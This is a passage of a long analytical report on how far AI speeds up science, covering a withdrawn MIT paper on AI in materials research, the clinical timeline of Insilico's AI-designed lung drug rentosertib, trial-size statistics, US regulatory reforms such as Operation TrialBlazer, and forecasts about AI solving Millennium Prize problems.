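These studies lack an experiment that follows AI-generated ideas all the way to finished products. In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, appeared to provide one. It described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and claimed that the scientists with AI discovered more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and developed more new products.

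This paper would have been the best evidence available. Giving scientists AI in random order would have dealt with the bias that arises when ambitious scientists adopt it first, and the patents and products would have shown that the extra ideas survived testing. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to the paper the same month.

On May 16, 2025, MIT announced after an internal review that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which mentioned the research, now opens with a note quoting the statement. Other articles carry no such warning. For example, Natural Selections' *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science* cites a "survey" of 1,018 materials scientists, apparently the same paper, that found 39 percent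 more patent filings.

MIT's decision removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it does not show that AI fails to help them. The paper had spread for six months even though the company was anonymous and outsiders could not examine the data. Its results were detailed and matched what many readers hoped or expected to find. A paper reporting that AI had sharply reduced a laboratory's productivity could have spread just as easily among skeptics. In either case, readers should ask who collected the data and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has been able to examine them.

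## AI-designed drugs and the length of clinical trials

Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to get from an idea about a lung disease to a compound worth testing in people. It expects approval to take roughly nine more years. The compound, rentosertib, appears to be the furthest along of the drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule, so it provides the most complete example of how long each stage takes.

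### From a target to a phase 3 trial

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe, and half of them die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two main drugs for it, both approved in the US in 2014, slow the decline but don't reverse it. In late 2019, Insilico's software combined data from patients' tissue with evidence from the scientific literature to rank proteins that a drug might act on. The highest-ranked kinase, one of a family of proteins that drugs can often block, was TNIK. Researchers had studied TNIK in cancer but had not tried it as a target in this disease.

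A second program then generated molecules shaped to fit TNIK. The first that chemists made blocked the protein, but they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team had to redesign them. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from target to candidate drug took about 18 months. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found no serious obstacle to further testing.

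The next trial, a small phase 2 study called phase 2a, began in June 2023. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, reports that 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the 17 on placebo.

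The gap of about 119 milliliters is encouraging but uncertain. Combining the published ranges for the two groups gives a 95 percent range for the gap of just below zero to nearly 250 milliliters. The company also tested three doses, and the best result from three small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

The safety results also raise a concern. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking one of the older drugs. Of the 18 patients on the highest dose, 12 (67 percent) finished the trial, compared with 88 percent of the placebo group.

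Insilico skipped the larger phase 2 trial that might have come next, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first phase 3 patient. The table combines the dates so far with the plan described in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Step | Ends | Months |
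|---|---|---|
| Prepare for phase 3 after the last phase 2a patient finishes | September 2026 | 25 |
| Recruit 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 |
| Follow the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Analyze the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

If everything goes to plan, the whole path from target to approval will take almost 11 years. Insilico says the industry usually takes two and a half to four years to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate, so AI saved one to two and a half years, shortening the whole path by 9 to 19 percent. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

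### How AI-derived drugs have done so far

The best-known success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), a study of companies built around AI. It found that 80 to 90 percent of these companies' drugs passed phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40 percent passed phase 2, which is close to the historical average.

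Those figures are now out of date, but newer articles still repeat them. The Business Times' *AI for life science* gives the same rates and compares them with 52 percent for conventional drugs in phase 1 and 29 to 40 percent in phase 2. It also reports that roughly 175 AI-originated programs have entered human trials and that an estimated 15 to 20 were due to start phase 3, the decisive late-stage trials, in 2026. Too few have finished phase 3 to calculate a success rate.

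The phase 2 figure rests on very little data. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data firm PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If those were the phase 2 trials and four succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. That range is too wide to tell whether AI has improved the odds in phase 2 or made them worse.

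Because phase 1 mainly tests safety, a high pass rate there suggests that AI designs safe molecules, but it is weak evidence of whether AI picks the right targets. Three well-known AI-discovered drugs did not get far. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes how Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial, and Buntz lists two others, a cancer drug from Exscientia and a skin drug from BenevolentAI.

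*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited." David Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that the team modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. Better success around phase 2 helped most, but much AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful.

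All this evidence concerns older AI. Insilico's software picked TNIK three years before ChatGPT appeared, and drugs designed with 2026 models will not finish phase 3 for years.

The FDA has not approved any drug that is clearly AI-designed, but a borderline case, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, could win approval soon. It came from a company that used Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the pill as designed with AI. Schrödinger's chief executive told the Hindustan Times that few people had heard about it because "we weren't calling it AI." pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the decision.

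The pill cleared the skin completely in over 35 percent of patients, more than two and a half times the rate for a rival pill. Both pills act on the same protein, so the result shows that computers can help make a better drug for a known target, but not that they can find new targets.

### More drugs for the same patients

Bruce Booth, who invests in young biotech companies at Atlas Venture, believes in AI for biology but expects it to make the industry's productivity problems worse for a while. In an October 2026 essay, summarized in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026), he argues that AI will create an abundance of drug candidates that all have to pass through the same trials. He already counts more than 100 programs against each of the eight most popular targets.

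Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, has the same worry. He says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that the work before trials used to take five to seven years and now takes less than two, so too many candidates will reach trials that already struggle to find patients. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* supports him, reporting that in recent years the number of drugs in development doubled while yearly approvals did not. Formation Bio has a stake in this argument because it sells itself on running trials better.

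Competition for patients could slow trials of drugs such as rentosertib, for which Insilico plans to recruit about 12 patients a month. If four more companies tested similar drugs at the same hospitals, and the hospitals recruited no more patients in total, each company would get two or three a month and would need about 11 years to fill a 320-patient trial.

But this assumes that hospitals are already recruiting everyone they can, which seems unlikely. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases per 100,000 Americans a year, or about 23,000 people. Many would be too ill or otherwise unsuitable, but the trial needs only 320. At the planned pace, each site will enroll one patient every four months. Probably too few patients hear about the trial, qualify, and live near a site with staff to run it. More hospitals could join, so recruitment for this disease could be faster. For a disease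 with a few hundred patients worldwide, there would be much less room to speed it up.

Better drugs would also increase the demand for large trials. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1. At success rates of 52 percent in phase 1, 29 percent in phase 2 and 58 percent in phase 3, 15 of them reach phase 3 and about nine are approved. If AI made all 100 work, approvals would rise elevenfold, but companies would have to run 100 phase 3 trials instead of 15. Higher success rates alone could therefore radically increase the number of new medicines, but only if someone could run nearly seven times as many large trials or make each one much smaller.

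### Does a better drug need a shorter trial?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that as AI gets better at designing drugs, clinical trials might take one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes to run. She argues that the length depends on operations and biology, and hardly at all on how confident anyone is in the drug.

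A clinical trial has four stages. The company first sets the trial up by writing the plan, persuading hospitals to take part and getting permission. It then recruits patients, follows them until the outcome is clear, and analyzes the data. A better drug mainly shortens recruitment, because it can be tested in fewer people.

Statisticians measure how well a drug works with the standardized effect, d. This is the difference between the average results of treated and untreated patients, divided by how much results normally vary from one patient to the next. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups:

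patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive for a useless drug at 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. Because d is squared, a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. The table shows how long a trial would last if every patient needed 12 months of follow-up.

| Standardized effect | Patients per group | Months at 20 recruits a month | Months at 100 recruits a month |
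|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 525 | 65 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 234 | 35 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 15 | 13 |

So Amodei is right that a much more effective drug could have a much faster trial, in this example 15 months instead of 65. Teslo mentions that researchers can also stop a trial early if interim data show an overwhelming benefit. But recruiting patients five times as fast shortens the trial nearly as much, from 65 months to 23, even for a weak drug. Neither a better drug nor faster recruitment can bring the total below the 12 months of follow-up.

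Teslo's distinction still matters because AI might make a drug more likely to work without making it work any better, and then the trial has to be just as large. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, and results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet those trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

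The trials need many patients because fractures are rare. Suppose 4 percent of untreated patients would break a bone during the trial. A company would need about 9,600 patients to detect a drug that prevents 30 percent of those fractures, according to a version of the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It would need only about 2,000 if the drug prevented 60 percent. A more effective drug would therefore help a lot even here, but being more certain beforehand that it works would not help much. Patients would still have to take the drug for years before enough bones broke.

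Rentosertib's phase 2a results imply a standardized effect of roughly 0.6. A trial would need about 120 patients to detect an effect that large. Insilico plans to enroll 320, enough to detect an effect of about 0.36 if they are split evenly between drug and placebo. The extra patients are a sensible precaution, because small early trials often exaggerate how well a drug works.

### Rare harms

Zasocitinib works extremely well, but its trials were still large and long. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). By the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, about ten patients per group would have been enough to show such a difference, or 30 per group to show that it beat an older pill. The trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients and ran for 52 and 60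 weeks. Takeda, which now owns the drug, relied on results from nearly 3,000 patients in its application to the FDA.

One reason for such numbers is safety. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial sees no case at all is

chance of missing the harm = 0.999^(patients taking the drug)

| Patients taking the drug | Chance of seeing no case |
|---|---|
| 33 | 97% |
| 160 | 85% |
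| 525 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

To be 95 percent confident that a harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients on the drug without a single case. This number does not depend on how skilled the drug's designer was. A more effective drug makes the problem slightly worse, because a smaller trial is enough to prove its benefit, and researchers learn less about its dangers from a smaller trial.

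AI might predict some harms, just as a liver chip can flag compounds that poison liver cells. But the AI's developers would need to show that it also catches rare harms, using evidence from large numbers of patients who took earlier drugs. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks that AI could cut five years from drug discovery but that nobody can use an algorithm to bypass safety trials in people, according to Fortune (2026).

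A trial with 3,000 patients can be short if it recruits them quickly. Enrolling them would take twelve and a half years at 20 a month, but only one year at 250 a month, and more money and hospitals can speed up recruitment. The delay before a drug's effects appear is harder to change. If a drug damages the liver only after two years, a trial that follows patients for one year will not detect the damage.

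Regulators also have some choice in how much safety evidence to demand before approval. Insilico hopes to win approval with a phase 3 trial of 320 people, about half of whom may be taking a placebo. A trial this small would miss a rare harm, but patients who are likely to die within a few years may reasonably accept that risk, and doctors can keep watching for harms once the drug is on sale. The same evidence would be much less acceptable for a drug that treats a skin disease.

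A medicinal chemist writing in BioSpace calculates that a century of medical progress in a decade would require more than 470 drug approvals a year, ten times the recent rate. If each drug needed 3,000 patients, trials would have to recruit 1.4 million volunteers every year. This is an upper estimate, because many drugs for rare diseases need far fewer, but a large increase in volunteers would be hard to avoid.

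### Early measures that stand in for later ones

Neither a better drug nor more hospitals can shorten a trial's follow-up period. The main way to avoid a long follow-up is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial of a bone drug could measure patients' bone density after a year or two instead of waiting for fractures.

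Short-term measures have worked well in blood cancers. Doctors can measure how far the cancer has receded long before they know whether a patient will live longer, and about 92 percent of FDA approvals for these cancers have relied on such measures. For solid tumors the share is about half. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumors and attributed the gap to shorter trials. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. The extra investment shows that companies value quick results, but it does not prove that the early measures predict survival.

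The classic failure comes from heart medicine. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but after an average of ten months, 63 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size. A company that had measured only heartbeats would have concluded that the drugs worked.

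The mistake was easy to make because the irregular beats did predict death. But a marker is a good surrogate only if changing it with a drug also changes the outcome. To check this, researchers have to compare the effects of several drugs on both the marker and the outcome, which means completing several slow trials first.

Rentosertib's phase 2a trial produced a possible marker of this kind. Blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring, fell most in patients whose lung capacity improved. If the link holds up, later trials might show within weeks whether a drug is working. The evidence so far comes from 71 patients and one drug, and lung capacity is itself a stand-in for how long patients live. Insilico plans to measure blood proteins in phase 3 as well, which will provide a much better test.

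AI should be good at finding candidate markers and comparing them across old trials. But Teslo studied the 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, and concluded that the science did not cause the delay. Rival companies each had part of the data, and an AI cannot analyze trial data that a company refuses to share. As with laboratory models of cancer, no company had much reason to pay for something its rivals could use. The approval process was also slow and unclear.

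Where no good surrogate exists, AI may widen the funding gap between diseases. If designing drugs becomes cheap while trials stay slow, Teslo expects money to go to conditions with quick, clear outcomes. Insilico has already made such a choice. Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat aging, and he suspects that TNIK contributes to it, but testing whether a drug extends life could take decades. So the company began with a lung disease, for which a trial can produce an answer in a year.

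### Where AI could save time

Teslo accepts that AI can already help draft submissions, choose hospitals, match patients to trials and manage data. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, fears that AI will remain limited to tasks such as statistics and medical writing, while the larger costs lie in negotiating with hundreds of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring them.

Rentosertib's schedule runs for 73 months from the end of phase 2a to the hoped-for approval. If AI did all the analysis and wrote the whole application instantly, it would save four months. Halving both the preparation for phase 3 and the recruitment time would save about 25 more, shortening the schedule to about 44 months. AI could help speed up recruitment by finding eligible patients in hospital records, but the hospitals would have to open those records and hire staff to treat the patients. Replacing the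 52-week follow-up with a reliable 12-week marker would save another nine months.

With all these changes, the last stretch of development would take a little under three years, about half the time planned. To go much faster, Insilico would have to start phase 3 before phase 2 had finished, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did. That would risk the cost of a large trial on a drug that might not work. A company could reasonably take that risk if it knew its drug had a 90 percent chance of working, but not if the chance were 10 percent. If AI made success much more likely, it could therefore save time by making companies willing to spend money earlier, rather than by making the trial smaller.

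Better AI would need better data to reach that level of certainty, and Teslo points out that the most useful data come from early trials in people. She distinguishes these small trials, which are mostly meant to show how a drug behaves, from the large ones that confirm whether it works. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the US. Insilico ran some of its first tests of rentosertib in Australia and New Zealand. If more countries made small trials this easy, AI models could learn from human results several times a decade instead of once or twice.

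## How regulators, funders and journals have responded

In 2026 the US government began changing how drug trials start and how regulators follow them. Officials often mention AI, but their most common reason is that early trials are moving to countries such as China and Australia. It is too early to know how much time the changes will save.

### Watching a trial as it runs

Hospitals running a trial normally send their data to the drug company, which analyzes them and later submits the results to the FDA. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report to it while they are still running. The agency agrees with each drug company in advance which signs of benefit and harm to report, and receives them through another company, Paradigm Health. The FDA will not collect every patient's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

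AstraZeneca is running one of the trials, a phase 2 study in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen is running the other, an early study in small cell lung cancer. At the time of the announcement, the FDA had received signals only from AstraZeneca's trial, and Amgen was still choosing hospitals. The agency had shown that the data connection worked, but not that it saved time.

The FDA hopes to shorten the delay before it sees trial results, which Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said can last years. It also hopes to shorten the gap between phases, when a company has finished one study but has not started the next. Companies would still have to recruit patients and give the drug time to work.

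Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, said there was an opportunity to cut total trial time by as much as "20, 30, 40%," according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). His figure is a projection made on the day of the launch. Makary said that 45 percent of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. If both figures refer to the same period, a 40 percent saving would mean removing nearly nine tenths of the dead time.

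The schedule for rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, suggests that a saving in this range is possible. Preparing for phase 3 took 25 of the 73 months between the end of phase 2a and the hoped-for approval, so removing those months would save 34 percent. But some of that time was presumably spent on work that a data feed can't replace, such as planning a larger trial. Even a 40 percent saving would make trials only about 1.7 times faster.

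### Before the first patient

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The trial can go ahead after 30 days unless the agency puts it on hold. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, launched a plan to shorten the much longer waits before and after those 30 days.

According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), companies apply to start a clinical trial an average of 380 days after asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting. The FDA's formal review then takes 30 days, after which ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months. In a slow case, the whole process takes a little over two years, and the formal review accounts for only about 4 percent of that time.

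Australia's regulator is hardly faster than the FDA, but its hospitals appear to be ready much sooner.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's decision | 30 days | 21 to 28 days |
| Other steps before the trial starts | Up to 13 months | 6 to 12 weeks to open hospitals |
| Total | Up to 14 months after applying | Under 70 days after submitting the final trial plan |

The real gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The 13 months is a maximum, and HHS took the Australian figures from a contract research company's paper, apparently written in 2016. People in the industry told Teslo that early trials start about twice as fast in Australia, not six times.

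China also appears to be faster at early clinical trials. Mikhail, who runs the FDA's center for biological drugs, reports in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that phase 1 trials can take up to two years to complete in the US but nine months in China. National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* gives the same two years as the time needed to start a first human trial, so it is unclear what the two-year figure measures.

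Some remedies are simple. Companies have often sent the FDA more data than it needs because the agency had never clearly explained what a phase 1 trial requires. Some have submitted more than six months of data on whether the drug remains stable in storage, although the agency needs only enough to cover the trial. The FDA has now put the manufacturing requirements on a web page and says that companies that follow them can save 6 to 12 months.

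The FDA is also considering a rule that would require a single ethics committee for each trial, however many hospitals take part. At present, if a trial has no federal funding, each hospital may review the same plan separately. If 20 hospitals each have a committee that independently has a 90 percent chance of deciding within two months, the chance that all of them decide by then is only 12 percent.

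HHS has less to offer on recruitment. Fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent are willing to take part. Doctors get little reward for referring patients, and some patients risk losing public benefits if a trial pays them. The department mostly promises to work with insurers and others on these problems.

### The expedited pilot

In September, the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot program for first human trials. Each drug company partners with a research institution, such as a university hospital or a contract research company, that helps prepare the application.

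The three main parts of an application are safety tests in animals or cells, manufacturing data and the trial plan. Companies normally submit nothing until all three are complete. In the pilot, they can send each part as soon as it is ready, and the FDA will comment on it. The 30-day review period starts when the last part arrives. Meanwhile, the institution can begin ethics review and negotiate contracts with hospitals.

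In its expedited investigational new drug (IND) pilot, the FDA gives priority to drugs that have not yet been tested in people, that the company intends to sell, and whose first trial will take place in the US. Applications closed on October 30. The agency expects to choose 8 to 10 pairs by December 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. The first drug applications should arrive in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), so the pilot has no results yet.

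Ten projects will provide only weak evidence. HHS reports that the time between asking for a preliminary meeting and applying varies by almost 700 days. If that means a standard deviation of about 175 days, the average for ten projects will be uncertain by about 110 days either way. The FDA is also choosing participants by comparing their applications, so it may pick projects that would have been fast anyway.

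### The case for taking time

The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the FDA's pilot as first proposed. Nobody knows how a new drug will affect people until someone takes it, and any harm may be irreversible. The center's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) warns that an institution that is paid by a drug company and hopes for more work from it might play down a worrying animal result or accept a risky dose. The danger is greater if the same institution also runs the trial and the ethics committee.

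The center also argues that the FDA has not shown that its own review is a major cause of delay. In fiscal year 2013, the agency put 125 of 1,410 new applications (8.9 percent) on hold, and more than half of those became active within a year. This is a good argument against weakening the review, but the pilot keeps the 30-day review period and leaves the final decision with the FDA. Wicks (2026) explains in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot's main purpose is to change what happens before the review starts.

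The conflict of interest is a more serious problem. The final design includes rules about such conflicts, but their success will depend on how strictly the FDA enforces them. Delay can also do harm, since some patients will die waiting for a drug that works, but those deaths are harder to attribute to anyone than a death in a trial.

In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026) welcome the effort to reduce delays through real-time trials but defend the time that companies spend cleaning data and meeting with the agency. In their experience advising drug companies, raw data can contain errors or leave out events that affected a patient's outcome. They also ask how the FDA could discuss a signal with a company that is not supposed to see the results until the trial ends.

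They also worry that checking results repeatedly can produce false conclusions. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If they apply that threshold at ten equally spaced checks as the data come in, the chance that the drug appears to work at least once rises to about 19 percent. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check, so real-time trials need careful design but need not be avoided.

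### Grants, ethics committees and journals

Academic scientists face many of the same kinds of delay. The table combines new figures with those Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. The estimate for grants comes from Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, which gives no source for it.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From applying for a grant to receiving it | 12 to 18 months |
| Ethics approval | 50 to 138 days on average |
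| Preparing a hospital for a trial | Over 160 days in some data, against a recommended 90 |
| Peer review | 17 weeks in one study |
| From preprint to journal publication | 199 days on average |

AI can help people write applications and reviews, but writing takes up little of the wait. If AI cut a reviewer's work on each round from six hours to one and nothing else changed, a 17-week wait would be five hours shorter. But reviewers might start a one-hour job sooner than a six-hour one, which could save weeks.

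AI can also lengthen the queue by making grant applications easier to write. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 projects in each round, and 100 scientists send one proposal each. If AI lets every scientist send two, the funder still pays for 20 projects, so the average scientist is no more likely to get a grant. But reviewers have 200 proposals to read, and applicants wait longer unless reviewers also get faster.

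There is more evidence that AI increases the number of submissions than that it shortens the wait for peer review. Scientists who use AI publish more papers, though AI may not be the cause, and OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. Blekhman says that peer review is already overloaded and that finding reviewers alone can take months. None of this evidence measures how much AI has changed waiting times.

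Blekhman thinks funding a proposal within four weeks, or reviewing and publishing a paper within two weeks, would help more than analyzing data ten times faster. This is plausible for a project that can't start without a grant, but faster decisions matter less for a laboratory that already has money and can work on something else while it waits.

### What made one laboratory fast

Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to having experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, the company built its own mouse facility, got its experimental procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It is now hiring engineers to add more robots. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI, and counts only one of the company's six modules, drug design, as AI. That is a little unfair,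 because another module is machine-learning infrastructure.

The counter-argument is that AI made the reorganization worth paying for. Suppose that designing a compound takes people 30 days and AI one day, and that making and testing it takes an ordinary laboratory 60 days and a reorganized laboratory one day. The table shows how many rounds of design and testing a team could complete in a year.

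| | Ordinary laboratory | Reorganized laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People design the compounds | 4 | 12 |
| AI designs the compounds | 6 | 182 |

Reorganizing the laboratory adds 8 rounds a year without AI and 176 with it. Few companies would keep veterinarians on standby for one new compound a month, but many might for one every other day. Most of the gain in this example comes from having both AI and the reorganization, so it makes little sense to credit either alone.

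Blekhman's practical advice still holds despite this objection. A university that buys AI and changes nothing else would go from four rounds to six. He expects large gains only after institutions change, as happened with computers, which firms had been buying for more than a decade before productivity rose in the late 1990s.

### How much of the reform is due to AI

AI can help institutions move faster by doing their paperwork or by increasing the pressure on them to change. Some reforms would have happened without it.

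Operation TrialBlazer looks mostly like a reform that would have happened without AI. HHS says it is responding to foreign competition, and China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the US share in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pagliarulo and DiAngelo's *Making sense of Operation TrialBlazer* reports that many of the FDA policies in the plan were already under way.

Government agencies are also making early attempts to have AI do the paperwork. ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials* describes a federal program to automate trial start-up and data cleaning, and a related project that will use AI to help hospitals open trials, including hospitals that have never done research. Both target some of the longest administrative delays, but they have only just begun. The FDA's real-time trials may also use AI for this kind of work, but the agency has not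 explained what AI does in either of the first two. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the agency to clarify what its wider AI pilot is for.

Evidence that AI has increased the pressure for reform is the hardest to find. HHS justifies its plan by pointing to trials that have moved abroad, not to a backlog of AI-designed drugs. But if AI produces far more drug candidates, companies will have a stronger reason to demand faster trials, and governments will have more to lose by refusing.

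If a reform would have happened without AI, the time it saves should not be counted as part of AI's effect on the speed of science, even though the reform may allow AI to achieve more. Reforms that depend on political support can stall. Makary resigned within weeks of launching the real-time trials, but Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reported that his policies were set to remain.

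## Forecasts and how to test a claim about bottlenecks

Many people have put dates and probabilities on what AI will do for science, and we can now compare some of those forecasts with what happened. AI succeeded in mathematics years earlier than most forecasters expected, but nearly all the forecasts about medicine are still open.

### A prize problem and its fine print

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists and other specialists since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the second survey, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The median estimates were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by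 2030 and 60 percent by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

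Even so, the question has not resolved. The answer becomes "yes" only if the Clay institute reports a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after a proof appears in a suitable journal. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions), explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible. He put the chance at 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. His 2027 forecast will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

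The 2030 forecast now depends mostly on journals and committees. A journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the only earlier prize came more than seven years after the solution. Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, also said "We haven't decided" about giving the prize for work done with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics*. Experts who gave low numbers because they doubted AI's ability were wrong, but those who did so because of the prize rules may still be right.

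Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were further off. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was in the 2040s in July 2026 and still 2035 shortly before the proof. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof. He had earlier told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would soon settle conjectures by the thousand and that a few might be high-profile. He was right about that trend, but he did not expect it to reach the Riemann hypothesis so soon.

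Some optimists did better. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The first solution came 20 months later, from a rival. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who took the other side, only had to think a proof less likely than not to accept those odds, so we can infer little from the bet about how unlikely he thought it was.

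### Forecasts that have come due

In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows three of the results.

| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
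| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| What will hydrogen made with renewable power cost in 2024? | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | 320,000 tons | 600,000 tons | 10,000 tons |

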